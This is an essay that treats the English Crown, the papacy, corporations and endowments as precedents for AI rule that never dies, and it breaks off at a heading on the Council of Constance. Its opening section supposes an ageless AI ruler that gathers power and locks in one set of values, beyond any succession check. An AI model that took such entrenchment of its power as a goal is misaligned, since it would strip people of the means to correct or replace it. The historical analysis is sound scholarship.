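# Long-lived corporations, churches and republics as precedents for AI rule that never dies

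## What it means for an authority not to die

An undying authority is an office or body whose legal existence and powers continue when the people in it die or leave. Examples include the English Crown, the papacy, the old chartered trading companies, and any college that still spends income from the gift of a donor who died five centuries ago. Lawyers and political writers have long studied such bodies, often to settle who holds what after a death. AI is a newer reason to study them. Software does not age, so a state that handed its decisions and their enforcement to AI systems (an AI-run institution) might keep the same ruler for as long as someone kept the machines running. Nobody has lived under such a government, but there are records from the many centuries in which people have lived under authorities that outlast their members.

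### The succession objection

An old objection to rule by one excellent person is that the ruler dies and somebody unknown takes over. In *Politics*, Aristotle supposed for the sake of argument that kingship was the best arrangement, but argued that if the king's children are no better than anybody else, their succession will do harm. He thought it too much to ask of human nature that a king pass over his own children, as a defender of monarchy might propose.

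Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, argued in his *Discourses* that kingdoms that depend on one man's *virtù* (roughly, his ability and force of character) do not last, because the quality ends with him and seldom reappears in his heir. He concluded that a state needs a prince who organises it so that it can maintain itself after he dies.

Rome is the standard example of a government that depended on its ruler's character. In *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, Edward Gibbon called the years from Domitian's death in 96 to Commodus's accession in 180 the happiest in human history, but added that this happiness "depended on the character of a single man". The senate and the laws could display a good emperor's virtues but could not correct a bad one's vices. The emperors of that period even chose their successors well, by adopting capable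 men. Nerva, for example, passed over his own relations for Trajan, a stranger. The run of good emperors ended when Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his son Commodus.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government*, gave a reason to worry about good reigns in particular. People who trust their prince let him act outside the law because he does so for their benefit. His successor then claims the same freedom as a right of the office, although people allowed it because of the earlier prince's character, and the public has to fight to take those powers back.

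An AI ruler would have no heir and no deathbed, but it would escape only part of this. By Machiavelli's count, sixteen of the twenty-six emperors from Caesar to Maximinus were murdered, so old age was not what usually ended an emperor's rule. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *dictators die… and so long as men die liberty will never perish…* estimated that immortal dictators would last about four years longer on average. The exact number deserves little weight, since it comes from a forum comment about dictators, but its direction agrees with Machiavelli's tally. Rivals could still overthrow an ageless ruler, and whoever maintains an AI could alter it. The post itself raised the opposite worry, that leaders who never face a succession would keep gathering power until no insider could challenge them. The subjects of a bad ruler would then lose the protection of his mortality. *AGI and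 Lock-in*, from Forethought, contends that AI could hold one set of values in place for ages, but whether it could do so is a separate question from whether it grows old.

### How the law makes a person that never dies

The jurist William Blackstone set out English law's answer to the death of office-holders in the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). Besides natural persons, he wrote, there are artificial persons called corporations, which human laws create "for the purposes of society and government".

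Blackstone explained why corporations are needed through a problem about property. Suppose a donor gives land to twenty scholars so that they and their successors can study and pray. If the scholars are only a group of friends, the land must be conveyed again whenever one dies or leaves and another joins. The group also cannot make rules that bind its members, and no member has the right to defend its privileges on behalf of all. If the group is incorporated, the law treats all its past, present and future members as one person, "a person that never dies". Under this rule, called perpetual succession, the corporation stays the same person while its members change. Blackstone compared it with the Thames, which is still the same river although its water changes every instant.

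Corporations take two forms. A *corporation aggregate* has many members at once, like the head and fellows of a college or the mayor and commonalty of a town. It elects new members to replace those who leave or die. The majority decides its will, and it acts through a common seal because it is an invisible body and cannot sign for itself. A *corporation sole* is a single office that one person holds after another. Blackstone's example is the parish parson. If the church's land belonged to the parson as a private man, his creditors could claim it and his heir might inherit it. The law therefore gives the land to the office, and treats today's parson and the parson of seven centuries ago as the same person.

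The king, like the parson, is a corporation sole. *The Crown as Corporation*, by the legal historian F. W. Maitland, traces this classification to lawyers in the time of the judge Edward Coke, around 1600. Other lawyers spoke of the king's two bodies, one natural and one political. For Blackstone, the practical use of the idea was to prevent a vacancy between one officeholder and the next, so a new king has full powers from the moment the old one dies. Bodies with many members can be worse off, since a college that has lost its head can do nothing except appoint another.

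This kind of legal immortality allows a corporation to last but doesn't guarantee that it will. Blackstone listed four ways for a corporation to die: Parliament can abolish it, all its members can die, it can surrender its rights to the king ("a kind of suicide"), or it can forfeit its charter by neglecting or abusing its powers. He thought a corporation really had only one duty, to pursue the purpose for which its founder created it. Its members are human and will sometimes stray, so the law provides a *visitor*, an outsider with authority to inspect and correct the corporation. For a college or a hospital, the visitor is the founder, the founder's heir, or someone the founder named.

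Supervision by a visitor also had weaknesses. In a case about Exeter College, Oxford, in the 1690s, the House of Lords held that no other court could re-examine a college visitor's judgment. At Manchester, the Bishop of Chester was both visitor and warden of the college, so he was responsible for inspecting himself. The court of King's Bench did intervene there, suspending his power as visitor for as long as he held both posts and ordering him, as warden, to admit a man entitled to a chaplaincy.

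### Hobbes's artificial eternity

Blackstone could take the state for granted, since the king's consent created every corporation and the king's courts or other visitors policed it. A century earlier the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had asked what keeps the state itself alive. Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) opens with machines. If life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part within, then a watch or any other engine driven by springs and wheels has "an artificial life". By the same art, on a larger scale, people make a state, which Hobbes called an artificial man. (The political theorist David Runciman has since set states and corporations beside AI on similar grounds.)

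The people who make up this artificial man are mortal. Monarchs die, and over a generation so do all the members of an assembly. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes concluded that people who had created an artificial man must also provide for "an Artificiall Eternity of life", which he identified with the right of succession. Without it, he argued, a king's subjects would return to war whenever a king died, and an assembly's subjects would do so in every generation.

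In Hobbes's account, how authority survives a ruler's death depends on who rules. A democracy has no succession problem, because its assembly includes everyone and lasts as long as the people do. In an aristocracy, the ruling assembly elects someone to each empty seat. Succession is hardest in a monarchy, because the king's death leaves his subjects without a common representative, and a crowd without one cannot act jointly, even to choose a new king. The living king must therefore settle the succession, by a will or by leaving a known custom in place. If he does neither, the law presumes that he would have wanted his own child to succeed him.

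Hobbes concluded from this that if some other body has the power to choose the next king, that body was sovereign all along and the king was its minister. This is too strong as a general rule, since cardinals elect popes but don't rule the Church between elections. It is still useful to ask who chooses the next leader of any lasting institution. Roman emperors used a method that was neither election nor simple inheritance. They gave the intended heir a large share of power while they were still alive, as Augustus did with Tiberius and Vespasian with Titus, so that, in Gibbon's account, the empire would not notice the change of rulers.

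### Name, power and purpose

Aristotle used the river comparison long before Blackstone, and he was less satisfied with it. He asked whether a city remains the same as its citizens die and others are born, as a river remains the same although its water flows away. He answered that a state is a partnership in a constitution. If the constitution changes, the state changes, even if the people are the same, just as the same performers can make up a tragic chorus and then a comic one. Whether the state keeps its old name is a separate question. Whether it was still the same state mattered in practice because new democracies sometimes refused to honour contracts that the previous tyrant had made.

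Blackstone's comparison of a corporation to a river is enough to establish who owns the college's land, but not whether the college still teaches. Three things about an institution can survive or fail separately, and a claim that it "lasted a thousand years" usually doesn't distinguish between them.

An authority can keep its name after losing its power. Augustus understood that "mankind is governed by names", as Gibbon put it, and he and his successors called themselves servants of a senate whose decrees they dictated. Aristotle mentioned cities where kings had lost one function after another until they were left with only the sacrifices.

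Power here means the ability to command, tax, own and punish. It can pass intact to a body with another name, and it can grow while everything else about an institution changes.

The founding purpose is the one stated by the founders or in the founding document. Its loss is the hardest to see from outside, because the institution's name and power may both still be flourishing. Machiavelli accused the Church of Rome of losing its purpose, saying that the peoples who lived nearest to it had the least religion. He also blamed the Church for keeping Italy divided, so he was hardly neutral, and the accusation needs better evidence than his.

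### Drift, capture and rigidity

An invented case helps distinguish the ways a purpose can fail. A merchant dies and leaves farmland to a corporation of twelve wardens. Her deed requires them to spend the rents on boats that carry poor people across a river for free.

*Mission drift* is gradual movement away from an institution's founding purpose without an open decision to abandon it. One winter the wardens of the free ferry carry some paid cargo to cover repairs. The next wardens carry more, and buy a bigger boat for it. Each step has a sensible reason, but after eighty years the boats are full of wool and the poor wait on the bank until evening.

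*Capture* happens when the people who run an institution use it to benefit themselves. In the ferry's case, the wardens rent the farmland to their cousins at a tenth of its value and keep the boatmen's jobs for their sons. The ferry may still run, but badly. Hobbes thought anyone in public office faces this temptation, because they also have a family and friends of their own and usually put them first when their interests conflict with the public's. He used this to argue for monarchy, reasoning that a king cannot be rich if his subjects are poor.

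*Rigidity* is keeping to the founder's instructions after circumstances have made them useless or harmful. Suppose the town builds a bridge. Honest wardens would still pay crews to row empty boats beneath it because the deed requires boats.

The bridge example also shows a problem with the first definition. Suppose the wardens sell the boats and spend the rents on keeping the bridge free of tolls. They have abandoned their purpose if it was to run a ferry, but if it was to get poor people across the water, they are serving it better than the rowers did. Much of the disagreement about whether a real institution stayed faithful to its purpose is about how broadly to define that purpose, and founders seldom specify this.

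Remedies for one failure can also cause another. An institution needs someone with discretion to avoid rigidity, but wardens who are free to replace boats with a bridge are also freer to favour their cousins. Aristotle reported the argument that governing by written rules alone is as foolish as practising medicine that way, and that even in Egypt a physician could change the treatment after the fourth day. Locke gave the example of a fire, when a strict law would forbid pulling down an innocent man's house to stop the flames from spreading. Aristotle also gave the opposing argument that rulers have passions, which law does not, and that magistrates do many things from spite and partiality.

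### The cases

The institutions examined here differ in ways that bear on these questions. The Crown and the papacy are each a single office, but the Crown passes mainly by descent and the papacy by election. Venice was a republic under a ruling class that chose its own replacements. The East India Company began as a body of merchants with a royal charter and came to govern territory. Endowments carry out the instructions of a dead founder, which are often very detailed. All of these institutions lasted through many generations of members, which makes them useful precedents. They are also a biased sample, because institutions that collapsed early are missing.

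These precedents also differ in whether they have a document stating their purpose. A charter or deed of gift states one, so readers can compare later conduct with it. The English kingship has no such document; Blackstone classed the king among the corporations that exist by custom alone. Venice did not have a single founder. In Machiavelli's account, refugees from the wars in Italy gathered on small islands at the tip of the Adriatic and, with no prince to direct them, began to live under the laws that seemed most likely to preserve them.

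When a corporation is so old that nobody can produce its charter, English law presumes that it once had one. A historian cannot presume an institution's purpose and has to infer it from early rules and practice. The inference is weakest when the inferred purpose is minimal. If Venice's purpose was to keep the islanders safe and independent, the republic would look faithful to it for as long as it stood, almost whatever else it did.

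## The English Crown and the doctrine that the king never dies

According to Blackstone, the English throne is never empty, because Henry, Edward or George may die but the king survives them all. In medieval England, however, the king's peace, the royal protection that made violence an offence against the king, ended when he died. *The Crown as Corporation* repeats an old description of what followed, when "every man that could forthwith robbed another".

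The doctrine that the king has two bodies dates from the reign of Elizabeth I, when lawyers arguing over land began to distinguish the king's natural body, which ages and dies, from his political body, which does neither. Their arguments survive mainly in the case reports that the barrister Edmund Plowden published in 1571.

### Three cases in Plowden's reports

Edward VI, who became king at nine and died at fifteen, leased out some land of the Duchy of Lancaster, an estate that Henry IV brought to the throne in 1399 and later kings kept separate from other Crown lands. An ordinary landowner under twenty-one could cancel a lease he had granted, because the law presumed he was too young to judge it. In 1561 Elizabeth wanted to know whether she could cancel Edward's lease on the same ground.

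*A Legal, Constitutional, and Historical Defence of the Stewart Succession* (Haywood, 2024) recounts that thirteen lawyers, including Plowden, met at Elizabeth I's request to consider the Duchy of Lancaster case. They agreed that she was bound by a lease her half-brother, Edward VI, had granted while underage. They reasoned that the king's political body was "utterly void of Infancy, and old Age", and that because it was inseparable from his natural body, his youth could not invalidate what he did as king. This mattered in practice because kings inherit at any age, and few people would deal with a boy king who could later back out. Coke gave much the same reason in his report of *Calvin's Case*, a lawsuit decided in 1608. He argued that if a young king's grants did not bind him, his revenue would decay and he could not reward service.

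Willion v Berkley, which Maitland dated to 1559 and Haywood dates to 1562, concerned land that a Berkeley nobleman had given to Henry VII and the male heirs of his body. If that line failed, the land would return to the Berkeleys. It descended to Edward VI, who granted it outright to the Earl of Pembroke and then died childless. Pembroke had passed it on to Henry Cock, who let it to Henry Willion for seven years. The next day Lord Berkeley entered the land and threw Willion out, and Willion sued him for trespass.

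The answer depended on which of Henry VII's bodies had received the gift. If it was the political body, which always has a successor, Edward had been free to give the land away permanently. But the gift had ended with the last male Tudor if the natural body had received it. Two judges, Anthony Browne and James Dyer, decided that it was the natural body, because a political body cannot beget sons, and so found for Berkeley. Richard Weston dissented, arguing that a king's privileges apply even to land he receives as a man. The distinction protected a private family against a royal grant.

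Hales v Petit arose after Sir James Hales, a judge, drowned himself. Suicide was a felony and a felon's goods went to the Crown, which gave Petit a lease that Hales had held jointly with his wife. She argued that the felony was not complete until her husband died, and that by then the lease was hers. The court reasoned that the forfeiture dated from the moment Hales threw himself into the water, when he was still alive, so Petit kept the lease. Futility Closet's *Grave Matters* (2014) reprints the court's reasoning.

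That settled the timing but did not explain why a king should gain anything from a subject's suicide. Browne's answer, which Maitland quoted, was that the king, as head of the realm, "has lost one of his mystical members". The political body mattered less here than in the other two cases, since it explained why the act was an offence against the king but did not decide who got the lease.

The Duchy lawyers and Browne in Hales also meant different bodies. The Duchy lawyers described something invisible and ageless that belonged to the king himself. Browne, like Berkeley's lawyers in the earlier case, meant the whole realm, with the king as its head and his subjects as its members. Either version would do for a property dispute, but they have very different implications once the king and his subjects disagree.

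### An Elizabethan doctrine with older roots

The historian Ernst Kantorowicz made the doctrine famous with *The King's Two Bodies* (1957), which traced the lawyers' language to theology. Christians held that Christ was both human and divine in a single person, and that the Church was a mystical body with Christ as its head. Kantorowicz argued that jurists and political writers gradually applied these ideas to kings and kingdoms over several centuries, and that the Tudor lawyers inherited them without noticing where they came from. Maitland had already noticed the resemblance, and jokingly added a line from the Athanasian Creed after quoting one of Plowden's passages about a body natural in a body corporate and a body corporate in a body natural. Kantorowicz treated the resemblance as evidence that the legal language had come from theology.

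Kantorowicz accepted that the legal doctrine was Elizabethan, and he called it part of the ordinary terminology of English jurists of the period. Later scholars dispute how widely lawyers held it. According to Haywood, the law and literature scholars Lorna Hutson and Paul Raffield object that Kantorowicz quoted Plowden selectively and made a contested idea look universal.

Haywood's own evidence comes from Plowden's other major work, a treatise written in the Christmas vacation of 1566–67 to defend the claim of Mary, Queen of Scots, to succeed Elizabeth. Mary's opponents argued that English law did not let foreigners inherit land, so a queen born in Scotland could not inherit the Crown. Plowden replied that the political body purges the natural body of its defects, including foreign birth. When Haywood compared the treatise with the reports, he found that Plowden had left out Weston's dissent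 in Willion v Berkley, written of "the Judges" as if they were unanimous, and presented passing remarks by Browne and Dyer as rulings. Nobody had used the doctrine to let in a foreign heir before, but Plowden's readers were mostly laymen and could not easily have known that.

The lawyers on both sides of Willion v Berkley agreed that the king had two capacities and disagreed only about what followed from that, which partly supports Hutson and Raffield. Fortin argues in *The king's two bodies and the Crown a corporation sole* (2021) that Plowden's theory gradually displaced an older picture of the Crown as a corporation of many people. She also criticizes his reports for never settling on one definition of the political body. Haywood thinks this criticism is unfair, since Plowden was recording what advocates said for their clients.

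### Maitland's attack

Maitland thought the doctrine was nonsense, and coined the word "metaphysiological" to describe it. Medieval lawyers had managed without it. In the law reports he knew, they said very little about a king that was not literally true of a man, and they did not call him immortal. He argued that the Elizabethan version was also incoherent, because its inventors gave the king two bodies and two capacities but insisted that he was one person. He also thought that talk of kings who never die and can do no wrong was not harmless. His example was a historian's account of how a "personal king" and a constitutional one shared control of the British army in the Crimean War.

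His main charge was that the doctrine had no practical effect in law. A king with two bodies should have had two sets of property, but the doctrine never led the courts to separate the money in the Exchequer from the money in the king's pocket, or the land he held as king from the land he held as a man. Parliament had to do that by statute, and did it slowly. George III needed an Act before he could own land privately, as any of his subjects could, and Parliament was still clearing up doubts about royal private estates in 1873.

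The doctrine that the king never dies failed most plainly when a king died. Maitland called it "an idle jest" because the work of the state then stopped or even went backwards. Judges and ministers held powers that a particular king had delegated to them, so his death ended their authority and left their offices vacant. Parliament dissolved because the dead king had summoned it. Lawsuits stopped, and the parties had to begin again and pay for new writs.

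### The statutes

Parliament closed these gaps one at a time over three and a half centuries. The first Act, passed in 1547 just after Henry VIII died, let plaintiffs continue their suits instead of starting again. The Duchy lawyers met fourteen years later, and Parliament still had gaps to close after that, so their doctrine of the king's immortal body had not closed them.

The gaps became dangerous after 1688, when James II fled to France and his line became rival claimants to the throne. An Act of 1695 provided that officials would keep their posts for six months after William III's death unless his successor dismissed them. Parliament would also continue for six months, and if there was no Parliament when he died, the last one would reassemble. In 1702, after Anne succeeded William, Parliament made the six-month rule for officials apply whenever a monarch died, and provided that courts,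 commissions and lawsuits would continue too.

Queen Anne had no surviving children. Her heir would probably be in Hanover when she died, while the rival claimant lived just outside Paris. Under the old rules, England would have had no Privy Council, great officers of state or valid army commissions while it waited for the heir to arrive. An Act of 1707 kept the Privy Council in place after a monarch's death. It also allowed Parliament to continue for six months and required it to meet at once if it was not sitting.

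The colonies were slower to change. In Lower Canada, now part of Quebec, a parliament opened on 11 April 1820 and was dissolved thirteen days later, when news arrived that George III had died. Even in Britain, each new monarch had to re-sign every military commission until Parliament passed an Act in 1837. From 1867 a Parliament could run its full term even if the monarch died. After Queen Victoria's death, an Act of 1901 let public officials throughout Britain and the empire stay in their posts indefinitely, and no monarch since has needed to reappoint anyone, including the prime minister.

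*The Crown as Corporation* describes a case in which the doctrine caused a legal problem. After the rebellion of 1715, the Crown confiscated the estates of Lord Derwentwater, a convicted traitor, to hold for the benefit of the public. By custom, the tenants of his barony of Langley paid a lump sum called a fine whenever their lord died. Their new lord was the king in his political capacity, who legally never died, so it was doubtful whether they would ever owe a fine again. An Act of 1738 resolved the doubt by requiring them to pay on the death of each king or queen, as if the monarch were a private person.

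Maitland thought that what outlived each king was the organised community, which lawyers avoided naming by talking about the king instead. His best example was the national debt. A king had once closed the Exchequer and ruined the goldsmiths who had lent to him, so lenders wanted a better debtor, and Parliament began to refer in its statutes to money that "the Publick" owed. He thought the lawyers should have kept the older idea, which appeared in Willion v Berkley and Hales v Petit, that the king and all his subjects together formed a corporation.

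### Who speaks for the political body

If allegiance is due to an undying office, subjects may think they can serve the office by opposing the man who holds it. Coke traced this idea to the reign of Edward II and blamed it on the king's favourites, the Despensers. They held that people owed homage more to the Crown than to the king's person, and that if the king did not behave reasonably, his subjects' oath obliged them to remove him. Since no lawsuit could do that, they would have to use force. Coke called the opinion "damned" and its consequences "execrable and detestable", and noted that two Parliaments had condemned it. One of them met in the first year of Edward III, who was king only because his father's opponents had forced Edward II off the throne.

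Calvin's Case arose because James VI of Scotland had also become king of England in 1603. Robert Calvin, born in Edinburgh in November 1605, was an infant when his guardians sued for a house in Shoreditch. The defendants replied that he was a foreigner and could not sue for English land. As Coke reported it, they relied on the doctrine of the king's two bodies. They argued that James was one man with a separate political capacity for each kingdom, and that subjects owed allegiance to that capacity. On this view, a child born in Scotland owed allegiance to the king of Scots and was an alien to the king of England.

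The Lord Chancellor and twelve judges rejected this and found for Calvin. Coke explained that subjects owe allegiance to the king's natural person, which the political capacity always accompanies. Subjects swear their oath to a man and he swears one in return, which a political body cannot do because men made it and it has no soul. Treason was another proof, since the crime is plotting the king's death and a political body cannot die. According to Price (1997), in *Natural Law and Birthright Citizenship in Calvin's Case (1608)*, anyone born in a territory that the king held became his subject, with a right to his protection and to the benefits of English law.

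Coke had rejected the idea that subjects could be loyal to the king's office against the king himself, but Parliament revived it a generation later. In the spring of 1642 Charles I and the two Houses were quarrelling over who commanded the militia. The Houses had put it under their own officers without the king's assent, and on 27 May Charles forbade his subjects to obey them. In their reply, the Lords and Commons agreed that the king was the fountain of justice and protection, but argued that he dispensed these through his courts and ministers, not in person or at his pleasure. They said that the courts and ministers had to continue even if he forbade them, and that a judgment they gave against his personal command was still the king's judgment. The Houses concluded that because Parliament was the highest of those courts, its orders for the kingdom's safety carried royal authority, whatever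 Charles wanted.

In the summer of 1642 the Houses raised an army in the name of king and Parliament and listed the safety of the king's person among its purposes. In October it fought the king at Edgehill. A royalist could object, citing Calvin's Case, that the king's natural and political bodies could not be separated. A parliamentarian could reply that courts had long acted in the king's name without asking him. Both were right about the law, but the political body could not speak for itself, and the doctrine had no rule for choosing who should speak for it. The two sides fought over this for years, and in 1649 the winners executed Charles and abolished the office of king.

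### What the fiction was good for

A defender of the doctrine can say that Maitland expected too much of it. Lawyers needed a way to distinguish a public office from the person who holds it, and the idea that the king had both a natural and a political body gave them one. Coke listed three uses for the political body. First, it upheld the king's dignity by requiring him to give and receive property through formal records. Second, it met certain needs by preventing a gap between reigns, making a young king's grants binding, and removing the legal taint from an heir whom a court had condemned. Third, it kept the Crown's property together. Elizabeth was only Mary I's half-sister, so under the ordinary rules of inheritance some of Mary's land would have gone to a cousin. It stayed with the throne because Elizabeth inherited it in her political body.

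These uses are real, and the Duchy case adds another, since it made the government's promises reliable, but they all concern property and the succession. Maitland's evidence that the doctrine failed in the daily work of governing is hard to dispute. He compared what the doctrine implied should happen when a king died with what clerks and litigants actually had to do, and by that test it failed until Parliament intervened.

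Even the claim that the throne is never vacant, which Maitland himself allowed, needs qualifying, because the doctrine did not prevent interregnums. England had no king on the throne from 1649 to 1660. After the Restoration, lawyers counted Charles II's reign from the day of his father's execution, so a statute passed in 1660 is dated to the twelfth year of his reign. After James II fled in December 1688, the Commons resolved that the throne was vacant. The Lords at first rejected the word, since a hereditary throne is supposed never to be vacant, and William and Mary did not take the throne until February 1689.

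Routine government continued after a king's death because its staff stayed at work. Well before the statutes, minor royal officials commonly kept their posts if they swore allegiance to the new monarch, and from 1695 onwards Parliament extended this to the most important people in government. The monarch's role shrank over the same period. A medieval king's death stopped government because it depended on his personal authority, but by 1901 ministers who answered to Parliament made the decisions.

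Giving up power probably helped the Crown to last. Charles I and James II both tried to rule against Parliament and were overthrown, while their successors conceded power and kept the throne. It is harder to judge whether the Crown also kept its purpose. The nearest thing to a founding statement is in case law, where the Duchy lawyers held that the king's political body existed to direct the people and manage the public good, and Coke described the Crown's work as doing justice and keeping the peace. Judges and ministers still do that work in the monarch's name, but the monarch does almost none of it.

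## The papacy, its rival popes and the councils that judged them

The English Crown passes by descent, but the papacy falls vacant whenever a pope dies. The Church took more than a thousand years to settle who should choose the next pope and by what vote. Those rules broke down between 1378 and 1417, when first two men and then three claimed to be pope at once. A council of the Western Church finally got rid of all three. It also tried to make future popes answer to future councils, but within a few decades the popes had freed themselves from that control.

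### Peter's unworthy heir

The papacy's closest equivalent to a founding document is a passage in the Gospel of Matthew. In it, Christ calls the apostle Peter the rock on which he will build his Church, and promises him the keys of heaven and the power to "bind" and "loose" on earth. By tradition, Peter led the Christians of Rome and died there, but it is not obvious that the promise also applies to whoever is bishop of Rome four centuries later.

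Early bishops of Rome linked themselves to Peter by pointing to his tomb and his chair, but these were weak grounds. In the 190s, when Victor I relied on the tombs of Peter and Paul in a quarrel over the date of Easter, a bishop named Polycrates answered that Asia had the graves of great Christians too.

Walter Ullmann, a historian of the medieval papacy, argued in 1960 that Leo I, pope from 440 to 461, found a stronger argument in the Roman law of inheritance. *Potestas ligandi et solvendi* (Rojas Donat, 2005) restates the case. A Roman heir took over the dead person's whole legal position at once, including his property, the debts he owed and those owed to him. For these purposes the law treated the two as one person. An earlier pope, Damasus I, had described popes as heirs to Peter's government. Leo added that a pope inherits Peter's office and powers but not the personal merits for which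 Christ had granted them. In an anniversary sermon, which appears in English as *Leo Claims Special Role*, he asked his listeners to honour Peter in him, since Peter's "dignity is not diminished even in such an unworthy heir as me".

On this theory, a wicked pope has the same powers as a saintly one. Each pope also inherits directly from Peter, so a bad predecessor or a long vacancy cannot interrupt the succession.

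The historian Bronwen Neil objects to part of Ullmann's reading. In Roman law an "unworthy heir" could not legally claim an inheritance. Leo would not have wanted to say that about himself, so Neil thinks he meant only that he was morally unworthy. Rojas Donat instead says that an unworthy heir was still an heir, but that the treasury confiscated his share as a punishment. Either way the heir ended up without the estate, so Neil is probably right about the phrase. Ullmann's larger point still holds, because it depends only on the word "heir".

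A Roman heir could prove his claim with a will or a family tree, but Leo had neither. He said that the priesthood no longer passed by birth, as it had among the sons of Aaron, but went to men whom the Holy Spirit prepared and the Church received as its rulers. That was enough for Leo, whose election nobody contested, but it does not help when two groups of Christians receive different rulers.

### Election rules and the disputes behind them

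The clergy and people of Rome were supposed to choose their bishop, but emperors and Roman noble families often did so instead. The dispute that changed this began in March 1058, when Stephen IX died after eight months as pope. *Papal Elections on the Eve of Issuance of the Papal Decree* (Suchánek, 2020) reconstructs what followed from sources that disagree about much of it. Stephen had reportedly made the Romans promise to elect nobody until his envoy Hildebrand returned from the German court. The nobles installed the bishop of Velletri as Benedict X anyway, allegedly with bribes. His opponents among the cardinals, the senior clergy of the Roman church, left the city and elected the bishop of Florence as Nicholas II, probably in Siena. The troops of Duke Godfrey of Lorraine escorted Nicholas to Rome, and Benedict fled.

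Suchánek thinks Nicholas had, if anything, the weaker claim, because a small group had elected him, an outsider, away from Rome and without the Roman clergy or people. Suchánek calls this essentially a coup that the winners legalised afterwards. Their decree of April 1059, translated in Medieval Sourcebook's *Decree of 1059*, closely matches what they had just done. The cardinal bishops would choose the pope, then bring in the other cardinals, and the remaining clergy and people would consent. If wicked men made a free election in Rome impossible, the cardinal bishops could hold it elsewhere, however few they were. They could choose a man from another church if Rome had nobody suitable, and the new pope would have full authority even if war kept him from his throne. A second version of the text gave the German king Henry IV a leading role in the election alongside the churchmen, so people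 could now also dispute what the rule was.

Neither version dealt with cardinals who disagreed. In 1159 most of them elected Alexander III, while a minority elected Victor IV, whom the emperor Frederick Barbarossa supported. Alexander was still pope when the split ended eighteen years later. In 1179 he held a council at the Lateran, the papal palace in Rome, which required a pope to have the votes of two thirds of the cardinals. The decree, in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran III*, explains why. Other churches followed the "greater and the sounder part" of their electors, and if a minority claimed to be the sounder part, a superior could decide whether it was. The Roman church had no superior, so the council chose a test that required only counting, and threatened to excommunicate anyone who claimed the papacy with fewer votes.

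A two-thirds rule makes the winner clear, but it also lets slightly more than a third of the cardinals block any candidate. Clement IV died at Viterbo, north of Rome, in November 1268, and the cardinals who met there did not agree on his successor, Gregory X, until September 1271. The town's magistrates lost patience, locked them in and reduced their food. According to tradition, they also removed the roof.

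Gregory turned the magistrates' methods into law at the Second Council of Lyon in 1274, with the bishops' support and over the cardinals' objections. The cardinals had to wait ten days after a pope's death and then live together in a locked room, which is the origin of the word *conclave* (from the Latin for "with a key"). After three days they got a single dish at each meal, and after five more only bread, water and wine. Their income from the papal treasury stopped until they finished. The first conclave under these rules, in January 1276, needed one ballot. But the rules bound the cardinals only as long as later popes kept them in force, and a new pope suspended them that summer. Long vacancies returned, including one of more than two years that began in 1292, until Celestine V restored the rules in 1294.

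### Two popes, then three

By 1378 the Church had rules for who could elect a pope, how many votes a candidate needed and where the voters slept during the election. These rules did not help when largely the same voters elected two popes within six months.

Gregory XI died in March 1378, after bringing the papal court back to Rome from Avignon, in southern France, where popes had lived for most of the century. Most of the cardinals were French, but a crowd outside the conclave demanded a Roman or at least an Italian. On 8 April the cardinals elected the Italian archbishop Bartolomeo Prignano as Urban VI, and they publicly recognised him at his coronation ten days later. Urban then began to attack their privileges. McNally (1970), in *Conciliarism and the Papacy*, quotes Cardinal Robert of Geneva warning Urban that he was diminishing the cardinals' authority and that they would do their best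 to diminish his. The cardinals left Rome in groups, declared that fear of the mob had forced their votes, and on 20 September elected Robert as Clement VII, who settled in Avignon.

If fear had made the April election void, Urban had never been pope; otherwise, Clement was a usurper. The two-thirds rule could not settle the matter, because both men had received the required votes. The cardinals were the best witnesses to their own state of mind, but by September they had an obvious motive to remember being terrified. McNally leaves the question open, citing the historian Karl Fink, who held that the election was neither absolutely valid nor absolutely invalid, and that even the people closest to it could not have known.

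Each rival pope had his own cardinals, court and revenue, and the kingdoms of Europe chose sides. When a pope died, the cardinals on his side elected another, so the process meant to preserve one papacy kept both going.

In 1394 the University of Paris proposed three ways to end the schism: both popes could resign, they could submit to arbitration, or a general council could decide. The first two needed the cooperation of the popes, who had the most to lose. Benedict XIII of Avignon and, later, Gregory XII of Rome each swore before his election that he would step down if this would end the schism. Once elected, each found reasons to delay, and no court could make a pope keep a promise he had made as a cardinal.

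Thirteen cardinals from the two sides called a council to meet at Pisa in March 1409, although church law reserved this power to popes. The law also forbade anyone to judge a pope unless he strayed from the faith. *Nisi deprehendatur a fide devius*, a study of the twelfth-century lawyers who commented on that exception, finds them torn between protecting the pope's immunity and giving the Church a legal way to deal with an illegitimate pope. The council convicted both claimants of heresy, along with schism, perjury and scandal, and deposed them on 5 June. Three weeks later it elected Alexander V. The other two ignored the verdict and each held a small council of his own, so there were now three popes. Alexander died in 1410, and his cardinals replaced him with Baldassare Cossa, who became John XXIII.

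### How Constance removed three claimants

The German king Sigismund persuaded John to summon another council, which opened at Constance, in southern Germany, in November 1414. John expected it to confirm him as pope, since he had called it and Pisa had condemned his rivals. By the following March he had no influential supporters left at the council. He swore to abdicate, but on the night of 20 March he fled the city, gambling that the council could not survive without the pope who had summoned it.

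The members who stayed resolved on 26 March that his departure had not dissolved the council. On 6 April they adopted the decree *Haec Sancta*, which claimed authority over popes. On 29 May they deposed John for prolonging the schism by his flight, for trading in church offices and for his scandalous life.

Gregory XII was willing to resign, but only if he could do so as pope. On 4 July 1415 his representatives had a document read out in which he summoned the council, which had already been sitting for eight months, and then they announced his resignation. According to McNally, the members allowed this formality for the sake of peace and did not accept that their authority depended on it. Benedict XIII refused to resign. The council deposed him on 26 July 1417, after most of his Spanish supporters had deserted him, but he went on calling himself pope until he died.

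The Council of Constance never ruled on which of the three claimants had been the true pope. It set aside all three claims, which let the electors choose a successor without settling the question. Catholic tradition now favours the Roman line, and in 1958 Angelo Roncalli took the name John XXIII, discounting Cossa's earlier use of it.

The rival popes had all created cardinals, so the next election also needed care. The council adopted a special rule "for this time only", recorded in University of Oregon's *Decrees of the Council of Constance*. Six churchmen from each of the council's "nations", the regional blocs in which it voted, joined the cardinals as electors. A candidate needed two thirds of the cardinals and two thirds of each nation's delegates, so no nation could later say that others had imposed a pope on it. On 11 November 1417 the electors chose Oddo Colonna, who became Martin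 V.

### Haec Sancta and Frequens

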